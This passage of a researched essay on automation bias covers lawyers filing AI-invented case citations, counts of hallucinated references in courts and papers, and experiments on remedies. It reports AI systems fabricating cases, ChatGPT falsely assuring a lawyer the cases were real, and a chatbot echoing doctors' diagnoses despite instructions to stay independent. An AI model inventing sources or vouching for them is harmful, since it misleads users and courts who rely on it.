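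In April the judge ordered the lawyers to produce the decisions. Schwartz took this to mean that the court had searched for them and found nothing. He gathered the excerpts that ChatGPT had written, and LoDuca signed the statement submitting them, although he could see that they were incomplete. A careful reader would have found other warning signs in the text. *Varghese* starts as a claim over the death of George Scaria Varghese and turns into a complaint by Anish Varghese that an airline wouldn't let him board. It stops without a conclusion, and its docket number belongs to a different case.

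Schwartz also asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was a real case and whether the others were fake. It replied that they were real and that he could find them in the standard legal databases. This did not verify the cases, because the answer came from the system that had supplied them. His accounts of when he asked conflict. In May he implied that the replies had misled him before he filed the cases. In June he said that he had asked only after the judge threatened sanctions, when he already suspected the truth, and that the reply confirmed his suspicion.

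Castel found that both lawyers had acted in bad faith, and he fined them and their firm $5,000. He wrote that the record would have looked quite different if they had admitted the problem after Avianca's reply or his April orders. Trust in ChatGPT may explain why Schwartz cited the cases in March, but by late April he also had an embarrassing mistake to hide. Castel rejected his claim that he still had not imagined the cases could be fictitious.

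### How many cases there are

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the French business school HEC Paris, began collecting such cases in April 2025. His database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, lists decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material, and a few in which AI use was only alleged. It had 1,455 entries on 17 May 2026. Charlotin told Scientific American that growth had levelled off at about 350 to 400 decisions a quarter (*AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them*).

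The total has since reached 2,334, Robert (2026) reported on 23 November in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*. Charlotin had counted 462 cases in the first quarter of the year, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 by then in the fourth. He mostly credits better AI models and tools for the decline.

Part of the fall may reflect the time it takes him to find decisions. The database grew by 879 entries between the May and November counts. If the quarterly figures go by the date of each decision, courts issued only about 700 of these in that period, and the other 180 or so were older decisions that he added late. The figures for the latest quarters would then also rise as he finds more decisions.

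Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, counted 1,492 American entries in the database on 12 October 2026. Of these, 885 (59%) involved people representing themselves and 587 (39%) involved lawyers. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) gives nearly the same split for June. Entries involving American lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 and 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026.

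Lawyers and people without lawyers probably leave AI citations unchecked for different reasons. Someone without a lawyer may not know what a valid citation looks like or where to find the decision. A lawyer knows both, and by signing an American court filing certifies that it rests on a reasonable inquiry. The lawyers' cases are therefore better evidence that people skip checks they are able to make.

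None of these numbers is an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings contain AI-written material. Suppose lawyers file 10,000 AI-assisted briefs (written arguments) in one year, 1% of them contain an invented case, and courts notice half of those. That adds 50 decisions to the database. If lawyers file 40,000 such briefs the next year, 0.5% contain an invented case, and courts again notice half, the number of decisions added doubles to 100 even though the error rate has halved.

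The database also leaves out errors that nobody noticed, which UNC Law Library's author found "somewhat chilling." The count can rise because people detect more errors or because judges write about errors they might once have ignored. Entries don't record what the person believed or whether they tried to check, and they usually don't identify the AI tool. Vaquill found a tool named in only 117 of the 587 entries for American lawyers. About 57 of those mention ChatGPT or another GPT model, and roughly 30 to 40 name a product sold to lawyers.

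### An error repeated after a warning

The court orders behind the entries show more about how the errors happen. In *Ibach v. Stewart* (2026), two grandchildren appealed to the Alabama Supreme Court in a dispute over family trusts. Their uncle's lawyers reported a series of made-up quotations in the opening brief and six cases they could not find. In his reply, the grandchildren's lawyer admitted to misquoting two academic articles, which he blamed on his first use of an AI research tool. He wrote that the mistake "will not recur," but two of the next three cases he cited do not exist, and the uncle's lawyers had already reported one of them as missing.

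Even if the lawyer hadn't known that AI invents cases, they should have stopped trusting it at that point. Instead, the lawyer seems to have treated the problem as limited to two articles. Justice McCool described the rest of the reply as full of the same misuse, including a school funding case cited for a rule about dishonest trustees.

The court dismissed the appeal, so the lawyer's failure to check the citations hurt the grandchildren he represented. According to the law firm Maynard Nexsen's *Alabama Supreme Court Appellate Alert* (2026), he must also pay $17,200 of the other side's legal fees and double the costs of the appeal, and he can file in that court only if another lawyer co-signs. He is not the only lawyer to repeat the error. The Daily Record (2026) describes another who filed more hallucinated citations a few months after a federal judge had sternly warned against it.

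### A correction that kept the false claims

The lawyer in *Leiske v. Kidd* (2026), a dispute over legal fees in Delaware's Court of Chancery, was experienced with AI. Markus Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* reports that the lawyer chaired his firm's AI subcommittee and was leading a test of an AI search tool. He used the tool to draft and shorten arguments, left a junior lawyer and a paralegal to check the citations, and filed the brief without looking up the cases himself.

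On 27 January, the other side reported fabricated quotations and invented legal claims in his brief. He filed a corrected version the next day, which removed the quotation marks around the false statements but kept the statements. It still cited a 2002 decision, *Perconti v. Thornton Oil*, for the idea that people who manage a company on others' behalf usually have a financial stake in its success. Vice Chancellor Lori Will found no such idea in *Perconti*, which concerns the use of company funds for personal benefit.

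A day later he wrote to the court that the cases were real and supported his arguments, and he accused his opponents of seeking a "litigation advantage". The cases did exist, so someone who checked only for that would have passed every one of them.

Brinsa reports that the court fined the lawyer $2,500 but not the firm. The firm's policy required an experienced lawyer to review AI output, and more than 200 employees had taken its training on AI ethics. The court saw no point in ordering the lawyer to take a course, since he taught the subject to colleagues. His clients had already won the underlying dispute, so the false support was apparently unnecessary.

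### A tool that did not do what the lawyer thought

A different kind of mistake appeared in August 2026 in a homeowner's lawsuit against the insurer State Farm. In *Legal AI Can Fail Before It Answers*, Brinsa recounts that one of State Farm's outside lawyers reviewed the company's filings after the homeowner's side complained. She found seven citations to nonexistent cases across eight filings, along with wrong case names and false quotations. She had used Irys, a product built for legal work, and said she had believed that it checked citations itself and was connected to her firm's subscription to Westlaw, a major legal database.

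If that belief had been true, relying on the tool would have been much more reasonable. Irys does offer a citation check, according to its current documentation, but as a separate function, and it is advertised as an alternative to Westlaw. We don't know which version she had or what she saw on the screen. Her explanation also comes secondhand from a blog, and she gave it while facing criticism in court.

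Even a real connection to a legal database would not have made the output safe. In a 2025 article cited by UNC Law Library, Varun Magesh and colleagues found that AI research tools with such connections hallucinated in 17% to 33% of tests. Newer versions may do better.

Some people may not have intended to use AI. In 2026 a British prosecutor cited an invented case to the High Court, and two judges called the explanation "unsatisfactory". The case reportedly came from an AI response during an internet search, according to the Guardian, as quoted in the blog post *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (2026). West Midlands Police's invented football match also reportedly came from an AI search.

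### A second lawyer who did not read the brief

American courts often require a lawyer from elsewhere to work with a local one, who files the documents and shares responsibility for them. In a Delaware federal case, a magistrate judge found that three lawyers had broken professional rules over AI-generated citations. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that the local lawyer said he had received the brief at the last minute, but he took responsibility for its errors. The judge issued $3,000 sanctions against only the other two.

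Other local lawyers have also failed to check filings, and not all of them had the excuse of a last-minute delivery. In *Versant Funding LLC v. Teras* (2025), a lawyer who had never before used AI for legal work put a hallucinated case in a response. Local counsel filed the response without checking the citation, and both men signed it. In a Mississippi case described by FindLaw, two local lawyers agreed to sign their colleagues' filings without reading them. The court removed all four lawyers from the case, which left the clients without a lawyer.

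A second lawyer's signature may not add a second check, because each lawyer can assume that the other has checked the citations, as LoDuca assumed of Schwartz. In Skitka's cockpit experiments, pairs missed the machine's errors about as often as people flying alone.

### What lawyers say about their workload

Lawyers who have filed invented cases often blame a lack of time or help. One told a California judge in May 2026 that he had used Anthropic's Claude to draft a motion because of "tight time constraints", according to Bloomberg Government's *Lawyers Apologize for Fake AI Quotes in Trump Mass Layoffs Case* (2026). The State Farm lawyer blamed a misunderstanding about software, and the Delaware AI chair at first blamed a paralegal's review. Schwartz said that his firm's research service was inadequate.

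These explanations come from people who hoped to reduce a penalty. Being too busy sounds better than not caring, and admitting fault and giving a sympathetic reason may be the best strategy. Vaquill quotes a federal appeals court that fined a lawyer $2,500 and said it would probably have imposed less if she had been more forthcoming. Courts have also caught lawyers giving false excuses. LoDuca told Castel that he needed more time because he was on vacation, when he was at work and Schwartz was away. A Colorado lawyer falsely blamed an intern.

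Lawyers in two cases blamed their errors on the accidental filing of the wrong draft. One, a defense lawyer in a case involving the pillow company MyPillow, said his colleague had filed it. WBHM's *A recent high-profile case of AI hallucination serves as a stark warning* reports that the judge did not believe the error was inadvertent and fined him and his colleague $3,000 each. The other, a US Justice Department lawyer, said he had filed the draft himself. According to Brinsa, the department's misconduct office found that he had knowingly hidden his use of AI.

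The lawyers' use of their time is better evidence than their own accounts of it. Schwartz and LoDuca had a month's extension and filed two days before the new deadline. In *State National v. Dimon Treadwell* (2026), an Alabama federal case, a lawyer described putting his sources into ChatGPT, moving the outline to a second AI tool for a more refined draft, and repeating the process until he was satisfied. He had time for several rounds of polishing. When the judge ordered him to explain himself within a week, he answered 26 minutes late, which may mean his practice was overloaded or just disorganised.

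Lawyers' accounts, even if honest, could not show that workload causes these errors, because courts don't question equally busy lawyers who checked their citations. Researchers would need to compare the two groups, for example by counting how many other deadlines each lawyer had that week. Laboratory evidence gives the workload explanation little support. In Shaw and Nave's experiment, a 30-second limit made people worse at solving puzzles but no more likely to follow a chatbot's wrong answers. However, a short time limit on a puzzle is very different from a lawyer's workload over a week.

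A heavy workload excuses some omissions more than others. Legal scholar Joshua Yuvaraj argued in *The Verification-Value Paradox* (2025) that the time lawyers save with AI can disappear once they check its output as carefully as their duties to the court demand. Suppose a brief with 20 citations takes eight hours to research and write by hand, but one hour with a chatbot. The saving disappears if checking the citations takes seven hours, an average of 21 minutes each.

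| Check | Time for 20 cases | Total time | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 hour | 7 hours |
| Look up whether each case exists (1 minute each) | 20 minutes | 1 hour 20 minutes | 6 hours 40 minutes |
| Read each case (20 minutes each) | 6 hours 40 minutes | 7 hours 40 minutes | 20 minutes |

Reading every case takes up nearly all the time saved, as expected from Yuvaraj's argument. Lawyers who already know the cases, or need only a page of each, would save more. But a busy lawyer could still find time for the 20-minute check, which would have exposed the invented cases in *Mata* and *Ibach*. At $300 an hour, the check costs $100, while the median sum was $3,000 among the American lawyers' entries that Vaquill counted with a dollar figure. Lack of time is a more believable reason for missing the false claims in *Leiske*, where someone had to read the decisions to find them.

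Surveys show widespread use of AI but not how often lawyers check its output. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) collects several. In one industry survey, most legal professionals used general-purpose AI tools at work. In another, 96% of summer associates, who are mostly law students working at firms, said they had used AI on the job in 2026, up from 80% a year earlier. Many law students in a third survey worried about relying on AI. That worry may lead some of them to check its output, but the lawyer in *Leiske* failed to check despite knowing the risks well enough to teach them.

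### Invented references in research papers

Research papers allow a better count because anyone can look up every reference in a large collection of them. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. The papers came from three collections of preprints, which researchers post before peer review, and a 10% sample of recent papers in PubMed Central, an archive of published biomedical research.

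A program took the title from each reference, searched for it in two large research catalogues, and found 95.1% of the titles. The researchers then used a language model to set aside references to sources such as websites and news articles, and to repair titles the program had garbled. That left 1.54% without a match. Finally, they searched Google Scholar and kept only the references they still could not trace.

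An untraceable reference isn't necessarily an invented one. It may have a badly printed title, or come from an obscure journal that no catalogue covers. Such failures existed before ChatGPT, and their rate was fairly stable until late 2022. Zhao and colleagues treated that rate as normal and counted only the excess:

estimated hallucinated references = untraceable references − number expected at the rate before LLMs

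The method therefore estimates how many references are invented but cannot identify which ones. Suppose 150 of 10,000 references in a new batch of papers are untraceable, compared with 110 per 10,000 in older papers. The method would estimate that 40 of the new references, or 0.4%, are invented. The table gives the estimates for August 2025, the last month in the data. Its final column compares papers with hallucinated references to similar papers without them, by how much their last-named authors had published up to 2022.

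| Collection | Share of references | Number that month | Earlier papers by last author |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv (mostly physics, maths and computing) | 0.39% | 3,353 | 62% fewer |
| bioRxiv (biology) | 0.21% | 478 | 63% fewer |
| SSRN (social science, law and humanities) | 1.91% | 767 | 73% fewer |
| PubMed Central (published biomedicine) | 0.27% | 8,140 | 27% fewer |

Zhao and colleagues estimate that there were 146,932 hallucinated references in 2025. Their data cover only part of that year, and they assumed that the trend continued from September to December. Nearly two-thirds of the August total comes from PubMed Central, where they must have scaled up the result from their 10% sample. Neither step is unreasonable, but the method is not precise enough to justify the last few digits of 146,932.

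The researchers call the estimate conservative because their method ignores errors in formatting and spelling and checks only whether a paper with that title exists. It also can't detect when a real paper doesn't support the claim it is cited for. But the excess could include some references that are hard to trace for other reasons, if authors' habits changed after 2022. Still, several patterns point to AI as the main cause. The excess was larger in fields where abstracts showed more signs of AI writing (a correlation of 0.44), and in individual papers with more of those signs. Social science and computer science had the highest rates.

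In *GHOSTCITE*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) used a stricter method. Their program searched for 2.2 million references from 56,381 papers published from 2020 to 2025 at eight conferences and journals in AI and computer security. It flagged 2,530, which 16 people spent about a month checking by hand. They confirmed 739 as invalid, about 0.03% of all the references. Even allowing for a rise in 2025, that is several times lower than Zhao and colleagues' rate for arXiv. Peer review and the requirement for conclusive proof may explain some of the difference, but probably not all of it.

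The hand-checked data also show that authors cited nonexistent papers before chatbots were common. The share of papers with at least one invalid reference averaged 0.89% from 2020 to 2024 and reached 1.61% in 2025. Xu and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that many authors copied references from other papers without reading the originals. In their own survey of 94 researchers, 41.5% of authors admitted pasting in ready-made reference entries without checking them, and 76.7% of reviewers said they did not inspect references thoroughly. The sample is small, and people who care about bad references may have been more likely to answer.

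Zhao and colleagues found that invented references were spread thinly across many papers rather than concentrated in the work of a few careless authors. On arXiv, the share of papers with a small proportion of untraceable references (up to 10%) rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share with at least half untraceable rose by only 0.1 points. Most affected authors seem to have accepted a few bad references among many good ones. This would be easy to do with a chatbot that gives ten suggestions, nine of them real, especially for someone who checks only the first two or three.

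Authors with fewer earlier papers may miss invented references because they know their field less well. A specialist would notice a supposed landmark paper they had never heard of. Newer researchers may also use AI more, and they have fewer colleagues to catch mistakes. Papers by one author or a small team had higher rates of invented references than papers by large teams. By 2025, researchers who cited invented papers were publishing about as much as the comparison group, so their errors now enter the literature faster.

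Invented references also tend to look respectable. The named authors whom Zhao and colleagues could match to real people had published 69% more papers than those named in comparable genuine references. A well-known name may make a reader less inclined to look up the title.

Screening catches only some of these references. Moderators at arXiv reject papers with hallucinated references more often than other papers, but Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of such references still get through. When bioRxiv preprints containing hallucinated references later appeared in journals, 85.3% of those references remained. Peer reviewers usually know the field better than the average chatbot user, but that doesn't help if they don't inspect the references thoroughly, and most reviewers in Xu's survey don't.

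Even a good estimate of the share of references that are invented doesn't show how much authors trust AI. That share depends on how many references authors take from chatbots, how many of those are invented, and how many of the invented ones authors miss. PubMed Central's 0.27% could arise if 5% of references came from chatbots, 20% of those were invented, and fairly careful authors missed 27% of the invented ones. It could also arise if only 1.35% came from chatbots, 20% of those were invented, and authors missed them all because they didn't check.

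### Which explanation fits the facts

Automation bias best explains the cases in which someone kept the AI's answer despite having evidence against it. If Schwartz's account is true, he couldn't find *Varghese* and concluded that it must be hard to locate, because he couldn't believe that ChatGPT had invented it. The Alabama lawyer's opponents had given him a list of missing cases, and he cited one of them again. The opinion doesn't show whether he trusted the AI over the list or pasted in new AI text without checking it against the list.

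Other failures had little to do with trust in a machine. LoDuca trusted a colleague and never suspected that a machine had written anything. The *Leiske* lawyer relied on a junior lawyer and a paralegal to catch the AI's errors. Local counsel who sign without reading would pass on a human's invented case just as readily. These failures support Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu's point about doctors, that people may accept wrong information from any source they trust.

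Ignorance of the tool was a believable explanation in early 2023, when Schwartz mistook ChatGPT for a search engine. It still is for the State Farm lawyer and for many people without a lawyer. It is now harder to accept from lawyers in general, because *Mata* received worldwide attention and the number of American entries involving lawyers has risen every year since. More lawyers now use AI, so the rise doesn't prove that they know the risk and ignore it, but publicity alone hasn't stopped the errors.

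Confirmation bias seems an obvious explanation, because the invented cases support exactly what the lawyer wants to argue. ChatGPT gave Schwartz federal decisions on the very point he had to prove. The Alabama lawyer quoted a real case, *Auto-Owners v. Abston*, as saying that a jury should decide when a person ought to have discovered a fraud. The quotation was false, and the court in *Abston* had held that the question should never have gone to the jury. If he had read the case, he would have found that it favoured the other side. The *Leiske* lawyer dropped the false quotations but defended the conclusions, which is what someone already sure that the law was on their side might do.

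However, lawyers have a duty to argue for their clients, so they would ask for helpful cases even if they had no bias. Nickerson excluded this kind of deliberate one-sidedness from his definition of confirmation bias. A model that writes what the user asks for will also invent helpful cases far more often than harmful ones. To show confirmation bias, researchers would need to find that lawyers check welcome cases less carefully than unwelcome ones, but court orders contain almost no examples of lawyers reacting to invented cases that hurt their side.

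Opposing lawyers offer the closest thing to such a comparison, because every invented case is unwelcome to them. In *Mata*, *Ibach* and *Leiske*, they looked up the citations and found the errors, as confirmation bias would predict. But the ABA Journal reports that courts have also begun to criticise opposing lawyers who missed invented cases. In the Minnesota decision *Nuvola v. Wright*, the judge found it "troubling" that a lawyer had not checked the other side's citations. That lawyer had every reason to want the cases to be false, and had no AI tool of their own to trust. Neglect, or the habit of assuming that a properly formatted citation refers to a real case, explains that failure better than either bias.

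## What reduces unchecked acceptance

A remedy for unchecked acceptance clearly helps only if people reject more of the wrong advice and still accept the right advice. The easiest way to make people accept less wrong advice is to make them distrust AI altogether, but they would then reject much of the right advice too.

In the earlier example, an AI system was right on 80 of 100 questions, and a person who followed 95% of its right answers and 75% of its wrong ones got 81 right. A remedy that lowers both follow rates by 20 percentage points reduces their score to 69, because they accept four fewer wrong answers but reject 16 more right ones. A remedy that lowers only the follow rate for wrong advice by the same amount raises their score to 85. Both remedies lower the follow rate for wrong advice from 75% to 55%, so researchers who report only that figure can't tell them apart. The first remedy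 would make sense only if accepting a wrong answer did more than four times as much harm as rejecting a right one.

### Warnings and lessons

In *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,503 American adults in May 2025, and 70% said that generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes. About three-quarters of those who answered a question about checking said they checked its output at least some of the time. They may have overstated this, since participants in the experiment by Kim and colleagues opened a source in only about a quarter of the cases where they could. Respondents to the survey also marked the helpful and unhelpful parts of sample notices about AI. They disliked general warnings about mistakes and preferred advice to check the results, but the survey did not test whether either kind of notice leads people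 to check.

Blanchard and colleagues' review found that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects of the remedies it considered. In one trial it cites, the standard notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how far medical students followed its diagnostic advice. *Awareness, attitudes, and utilization of large language models among healthcare students* adds that the students in that trial already gave the advice less weight than is usual in such experiments. The notice may have made no difference because the students had little trust in the advice to begin with.

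A warning might work better if it states how often the AI is wrong. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) asked 175 university students to play doctors and decide whether each of 60 tissue images showed a disease, based only on whether it had more dark or light cells. A simulated AI labelled 50 images correctly and mislabelled the other ten, which all had 40% dark cells and 60% light ones. Some students first read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, others read that 80% were correct, and the rest read nothing about its accuracy. They then classified 25 more images without the AI.

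The table shows how often students made errors. The middle column covers images with the opposite mix of cells, 60% dark and 40% light, and the last column covers the type of image the AI had mislabelled.

| What students read | AI wrong | AI right, opposite mix | After the AI was off |
|---|---|---|---|
| "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| "80% correct" | 20% | 6% | 13% |
| Nothing about accuracy | 29% | 5% | 19% |

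Students who read about the AI's errors followed fewer of its wrong labels, and did about as well as other students when the AI was right. But the correct answer was visible in every image, so they could ignore the AI with almost no loss of accuracy. People who need the advice might lose more accuracy by doubting it.

In Vicente and Matute's experiment, only the students given the "20% wrong" message did significantly better than those who read nothing about accuracy, and only on the last five of the ten mislabelled images. Vicente and Matute conclude that stressing the risk of error works better than stressing accuracy, but their data don't establish this, because the difference between the groups given the two messages could easily be due to chance.

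Their other two experiments tested a general warning that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes. Among 198 people recruited online, those who read the warning made errors on about 17% of the images that the AI mislabelled, while those who didn't read it made errors on 30%. When the researchers repeated the experiment with 243 people, the figures were 32% and 35%, a difference that could be due to chance. A third group in this experiment worked without the AI and got only 4% of the same images wrong, so the warning prevented very few of the errors that the AI's advice caused.

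A warning's effect may also depend on the task. Researchers at Boston University found that a warning made people check a chatbot's summaries of sources more often, but didn't make them check its mathematics more often.

Blanchard and colleagues think more specific information is promising. They cite experiments in three areas of work in which descriptions of where an AI system tends to fail helped people catch its errors and rely on it appropriately. The firm with the import-duty chatbot could use such a description to decide which answers to check.

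General lessons about AI have done less well. Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, gave some final-year high school students a text about how ChatGPT works, its limitations and how to use it properly. All the students then solved maths puzzles with ChatGPT's recommendations, half of which were wrong. They adopted 52.1% of the wrong recommendations, and the text did not significantly reduce this, but students who had read it ignored more of the right ones. Qazi's first trial suggests that a longer course may not be enough either.

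### Deciding before seeing the advice

People who reach their own answer first have something to compare with the AI's. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this idea on 199 people making nutrition decisions. Some had to decide before seeing the AI's suggestion and could then change their minds. Others had to wait for the suggestion or click a button to see it. The researchers call these designs cognitive forcing because they push people to think before accepting an answer.

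Cognitive forcing designs reduced overreliance compared with showing each suggestion alongside an explanation. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. People who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more than those who don't.

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) varied when 70 American doctors saw advice from a customised version of GPT-4. Twenty-seven saw the AI's analysis of each written case before giving their own. The other 43 first wrote down their diagnoses and next steps, pasted them into the chatbot, and could revise them after seeing its reply. In both groups, the chatbot could also compare its analysis with the doctor's and point out disagreements.

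Doctors who saw the AI first scored 85% on average, and those who decided first scored 82%. The difference could be due to chance (95% confidence interval, −1.7 to 7.6 points). On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, the doctors who saw the AI first scored 8.9 points higher, a statistically significant difference. Both groups did better than the 75% that the doctors who decided first had scored before seeing the AI's reply.

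Despite these results, deciding first may still protect people from wrong advice. The researchers planted no errors and did not compare the groups separately on right and wrong advice. The AI scored about 87% alone, so doctors usually gained by deferring to it, and a procedure that makes them harder to sway could easily look worse in such a trial.

Among doctors who decided first, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 36% of cases after they saw the AI's reply and fell in 8%. The 8% includes the negative consultations that a remedy should prevent. The trial can't show whether negative consultations were more common among doctors who saw the AI's reply first, because those doctors gave no answer before seeing it.

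The trial also found that seeing the doctor's answer first influenced the chatbot, even though it had been instructed to analyse each case independently. In a sample of 58 cases, the chatbot's list of diagnoses contained all three of the doctor's in 48% of cases when the doctor went first, but in only 3% when the chatbot did. When the doctor went first, the chatbot's agreement was therefore not a fully independent second opinion.

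Doctors could keep the AI from echoing their diagnosis by writing it down and then asking about the case without revealing it. They would still have their own answer to compare with the AI's. Everett and colleagues did not test this version. Its main risk is probably confirmation bias, because people who have committed to an answer may defend it against good advice as well as bad.

### Signals of reliability

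Answering each question before seeing the AI's advice takes effort every time, even though most of the advice may be right. A signal that marks doubtful advice could let people save that effort for the questions that need it.

Qazi and colleagues tested such a signal in a second trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They gave 72 doctors with AI training six written cases and optional access to ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations. Three of the recommendations contained serious planted errors. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, and an accuracy rating and traffic-light colour for each recommendation. Each rating was the average of ratings from three language models made by different developers.

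Doctors with the ratings scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval, 1.4 to 13.9). That is about half the drop in scores that flawed advice caused in Qazi's first trial, although the two trials used different models and doctors.

The average covers all six cases, so it doesn't show whether doctors rejected more of the bad advice or accepted more of the good. They might have done much better on the flawed cases and slightly worse on the others. The trial also can't separate the effect of the benchmark figure from that of the coloured lights.

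The lights may work less well on a chatbot's natural mistakes than on planted ones. Other models can often detect an error that a researcher has inserted, but models trained on much of the same text as the chatbot may make the same mistakes. Suppose ten of 100 answers are wrong, and the light turns red for eight of those ten and for nine of the 90 right answers. A doctor who checks only the 17 red answers can find eight of the errors, and two of the 83 green answers (2.4%) are wrong. If the rating models make most of the same mistakes as the chatbot and flag only three of its errors, seven of the 88 green answers (8%) are wrong. That is only slightly below the 10% error rate without the light, but the doctor may now trust those answers more.

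How an interface displays uncertainty can also affect whether people check the answer. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared uncertainty shown for a whole answer, for individual words, and for the relations between facts in the answer. With a rating for the whole answer, participants used outside sources less when the model was right than when it was wrong, which is the desired effect. Participants who saw uncertainty for the relations between facts checked less than the comparison group. One said this was because the tool seemed "to summarize all key information". A detailed display of uncertainty can evidently make an answer look more complete, much as an explanation can.

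### Help with checking

A signal can direct people to a doubtful answer, but they still have to check whether it is wrong. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked 162 participants to each judge 15 answers that an AI system had supposedly extracted from articles about wildlife conservation. Participants could consult either the full article, the three paragraphs that a search program ranked as most relevant, or a language model's explanation.

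The researchers reported overall accuracy and how many answers people accepted. The follow rates in the table are calculated from those two figures, assuming exactly 30% of the answers were wrong.

| Help provided | Time per answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 seconds | 91% | 26% | 85.7% |
| Retrieved paragraphs | 33.0 seconds | 84% | 19% | 83.1% |
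| Model's explanation | 25.4 seconds | 98% | 60% | 80.8% |

People with the retrieved paragraphs worked over a quarter faster than those with the full article and were equally good at telling right answers from wrong ones. Both groups followed right answers about 65 percentage points more often than wrong ones. But the group with the paragraphs was more suspicious in general and rejected more of the right answers. Irons and colleagues suggest that people may have rejected answers when the paragraphs didn't contain enough to confirm them.

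The explanations saved the most time, but people who used them accepted more than twice as many wrong answers as people with the full article. Most of this harm doesn't show up in overall accuracy, and the accuracy differences between the three groups could be due to chance. At the follow rates in the table, the explanations would produce the highest accuracy if the AI were right more than about 82% of the time, because people with explanations accepted nearly every answer. That higher accuracy would be of little help to someone checking the answers for errors.

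The wording of the experiment probably made the explanations more misleading than necessary. Irons and colleagues instructed the model to justify every answer, including the wrong ones, but told participants that a different AI would check the answer and explain why it thought the answer was correct or not. The model sometimes pointed out an error anyway, but a model told to look for errors might have found more. The researchers recommend testing explanations that give the case for and against an answer. Such explanations reduced overreliance in earlier work but did not eliminate it.

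Unlike the explanation, which gave people someone else's judgement, the retrieved paragraphs gave them evidence to judge for themselves. The links and explanations that Kim and colleagues tested differ in the same way. But when an answer was a list or a summary that drew on several parts of the article, people did best with the full text, although its advantage over the paragraphs could be due to chance.

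Other research also supports giving people a way to check. In *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, McVerry (2026) reports that Liao and Sundar found people trusted a chatbot more when it was more conversational, even when it gave them false information. According to McVerry, they also found that verification tools may restore some scepticism, but scepticism is useful only if people direct it mainly at the false information.

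People who use AI to check information may lose some of their own ability to check it. MIT's *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news* describes a four-week study of 67 people, in which those who relied on AI systems to verify facts became worse at spotting misinformation on their own. The study was small, but a tool that improves people's judgements today could leave them less able to catch its mistakes later.

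### Making advice harder to accept

Designers can also add friction, so that people have to think before accepting an answer. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2025), Bo, Wan and Anderson tested three ways of doing this with 400 people. Participants solved logic problems from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, or estimated quantities from images. They answered first by themselves, then again after seeing advice from a language model.

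Some participants saw a disclaimer with the advice, and others saw highlighting on the parts where the model was uncertain. A third group received an "implicit answer", which Blanchard and colleagues describe as advice that supports an answer without stating it. For example, the advice might explain why four of the five options in a logic problem are wrong and leave the user to work out that the fifth is right.

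Disclaimers, hidden answers and highlighting of uncertain words reduced overreliance but generally did not improve appropriate reliance. People followed less wrong advice mostly because they followed less advice overall. This isn't surprising for disclaimers and hidden answers, which make all advice less convenient, whether it is right or wrong. Highlighting could in principle do better, but only if the highlighted words are the ones that are wrong. In some conditions, people also became more confident after wrongly accepting or rejecting the advice.

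Friction aimed at likely errors has had better results in a workplace. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Nudge Users to Catch Generative AI Errors* describes a field experiment by MIT and the consulting firm Accenture, in which labels marked possible errors and omissions in AI-written text. The labels drew users' attention to content that needed checking without making them less efficient. Marking omissions is unusual, and it is valuable because readers can't notice a missing fact by rereading the text. As with Qazi's traffic lights, readers may look less carefully at unlabeled text.

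### Accountability

People may check more carefully if they expect to answer for the result. In *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested this in their simulated cockpit. Students who were accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions showed less automation bias than students who were not. A general warning can make people reject correct advice too, but in that setting a student who checks a reliable gauge will reject a wrong instruction and still follow a right one.

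In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, participants who were rewarded for accurate answers and penalized for inaccurate ones asked for AI advice less often and followed it less. They also said "I don't know" more often, though still far less often than people without AI. All the advice in these experiments was wrong, so the results can't show whether participants would also have rejected correct advice. Shaw and Nave's participants, who received immediate feedback as well as a bonus, rejected more wrong advice while still following correct advice.

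Accountability probably works best when review is certain and prompt. The students in the cockpit experiment knew that someone would review their performance. Lawyers were accountable for their citations before chatbots existed, yet many file invented ones. A lawyer may think it unlikely that anyone will look up a particular case, and the penalty may come months later.

Organisations can also be accountable for what their chatbots tell people. Blanchard and colleagues describe *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, in which a tribunal held the airline responsible for a customer's loss after the chatbot on its website gave misleading information, even though the correct information was available elsewhere on the site. This gives the company a reason to make its chatbot more accurate, which takes far less effort than having thousands of customers check its answers.

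### Court rules and citation checkers

In 2023 Brantley Starr, a federal judge in Texas, began requiring lawyers to certify either that they had used no generative AI in their filings or that a person had checked the AI-written text against printed law reports or a traditional legal database. The federal appeals court for the region proposed a similar rule but dropped it in 2024.

Such a certificate adds little to what lawyers already promise by signing a filing, but it names the check and reminds them of it just before they file. Lawyers can still sign it without thinking, like the local lawyers who signed briefs without reading them. Researchers could test its effect by comparing errors in courts that introduced a certificate with errors in similar courts that did not.

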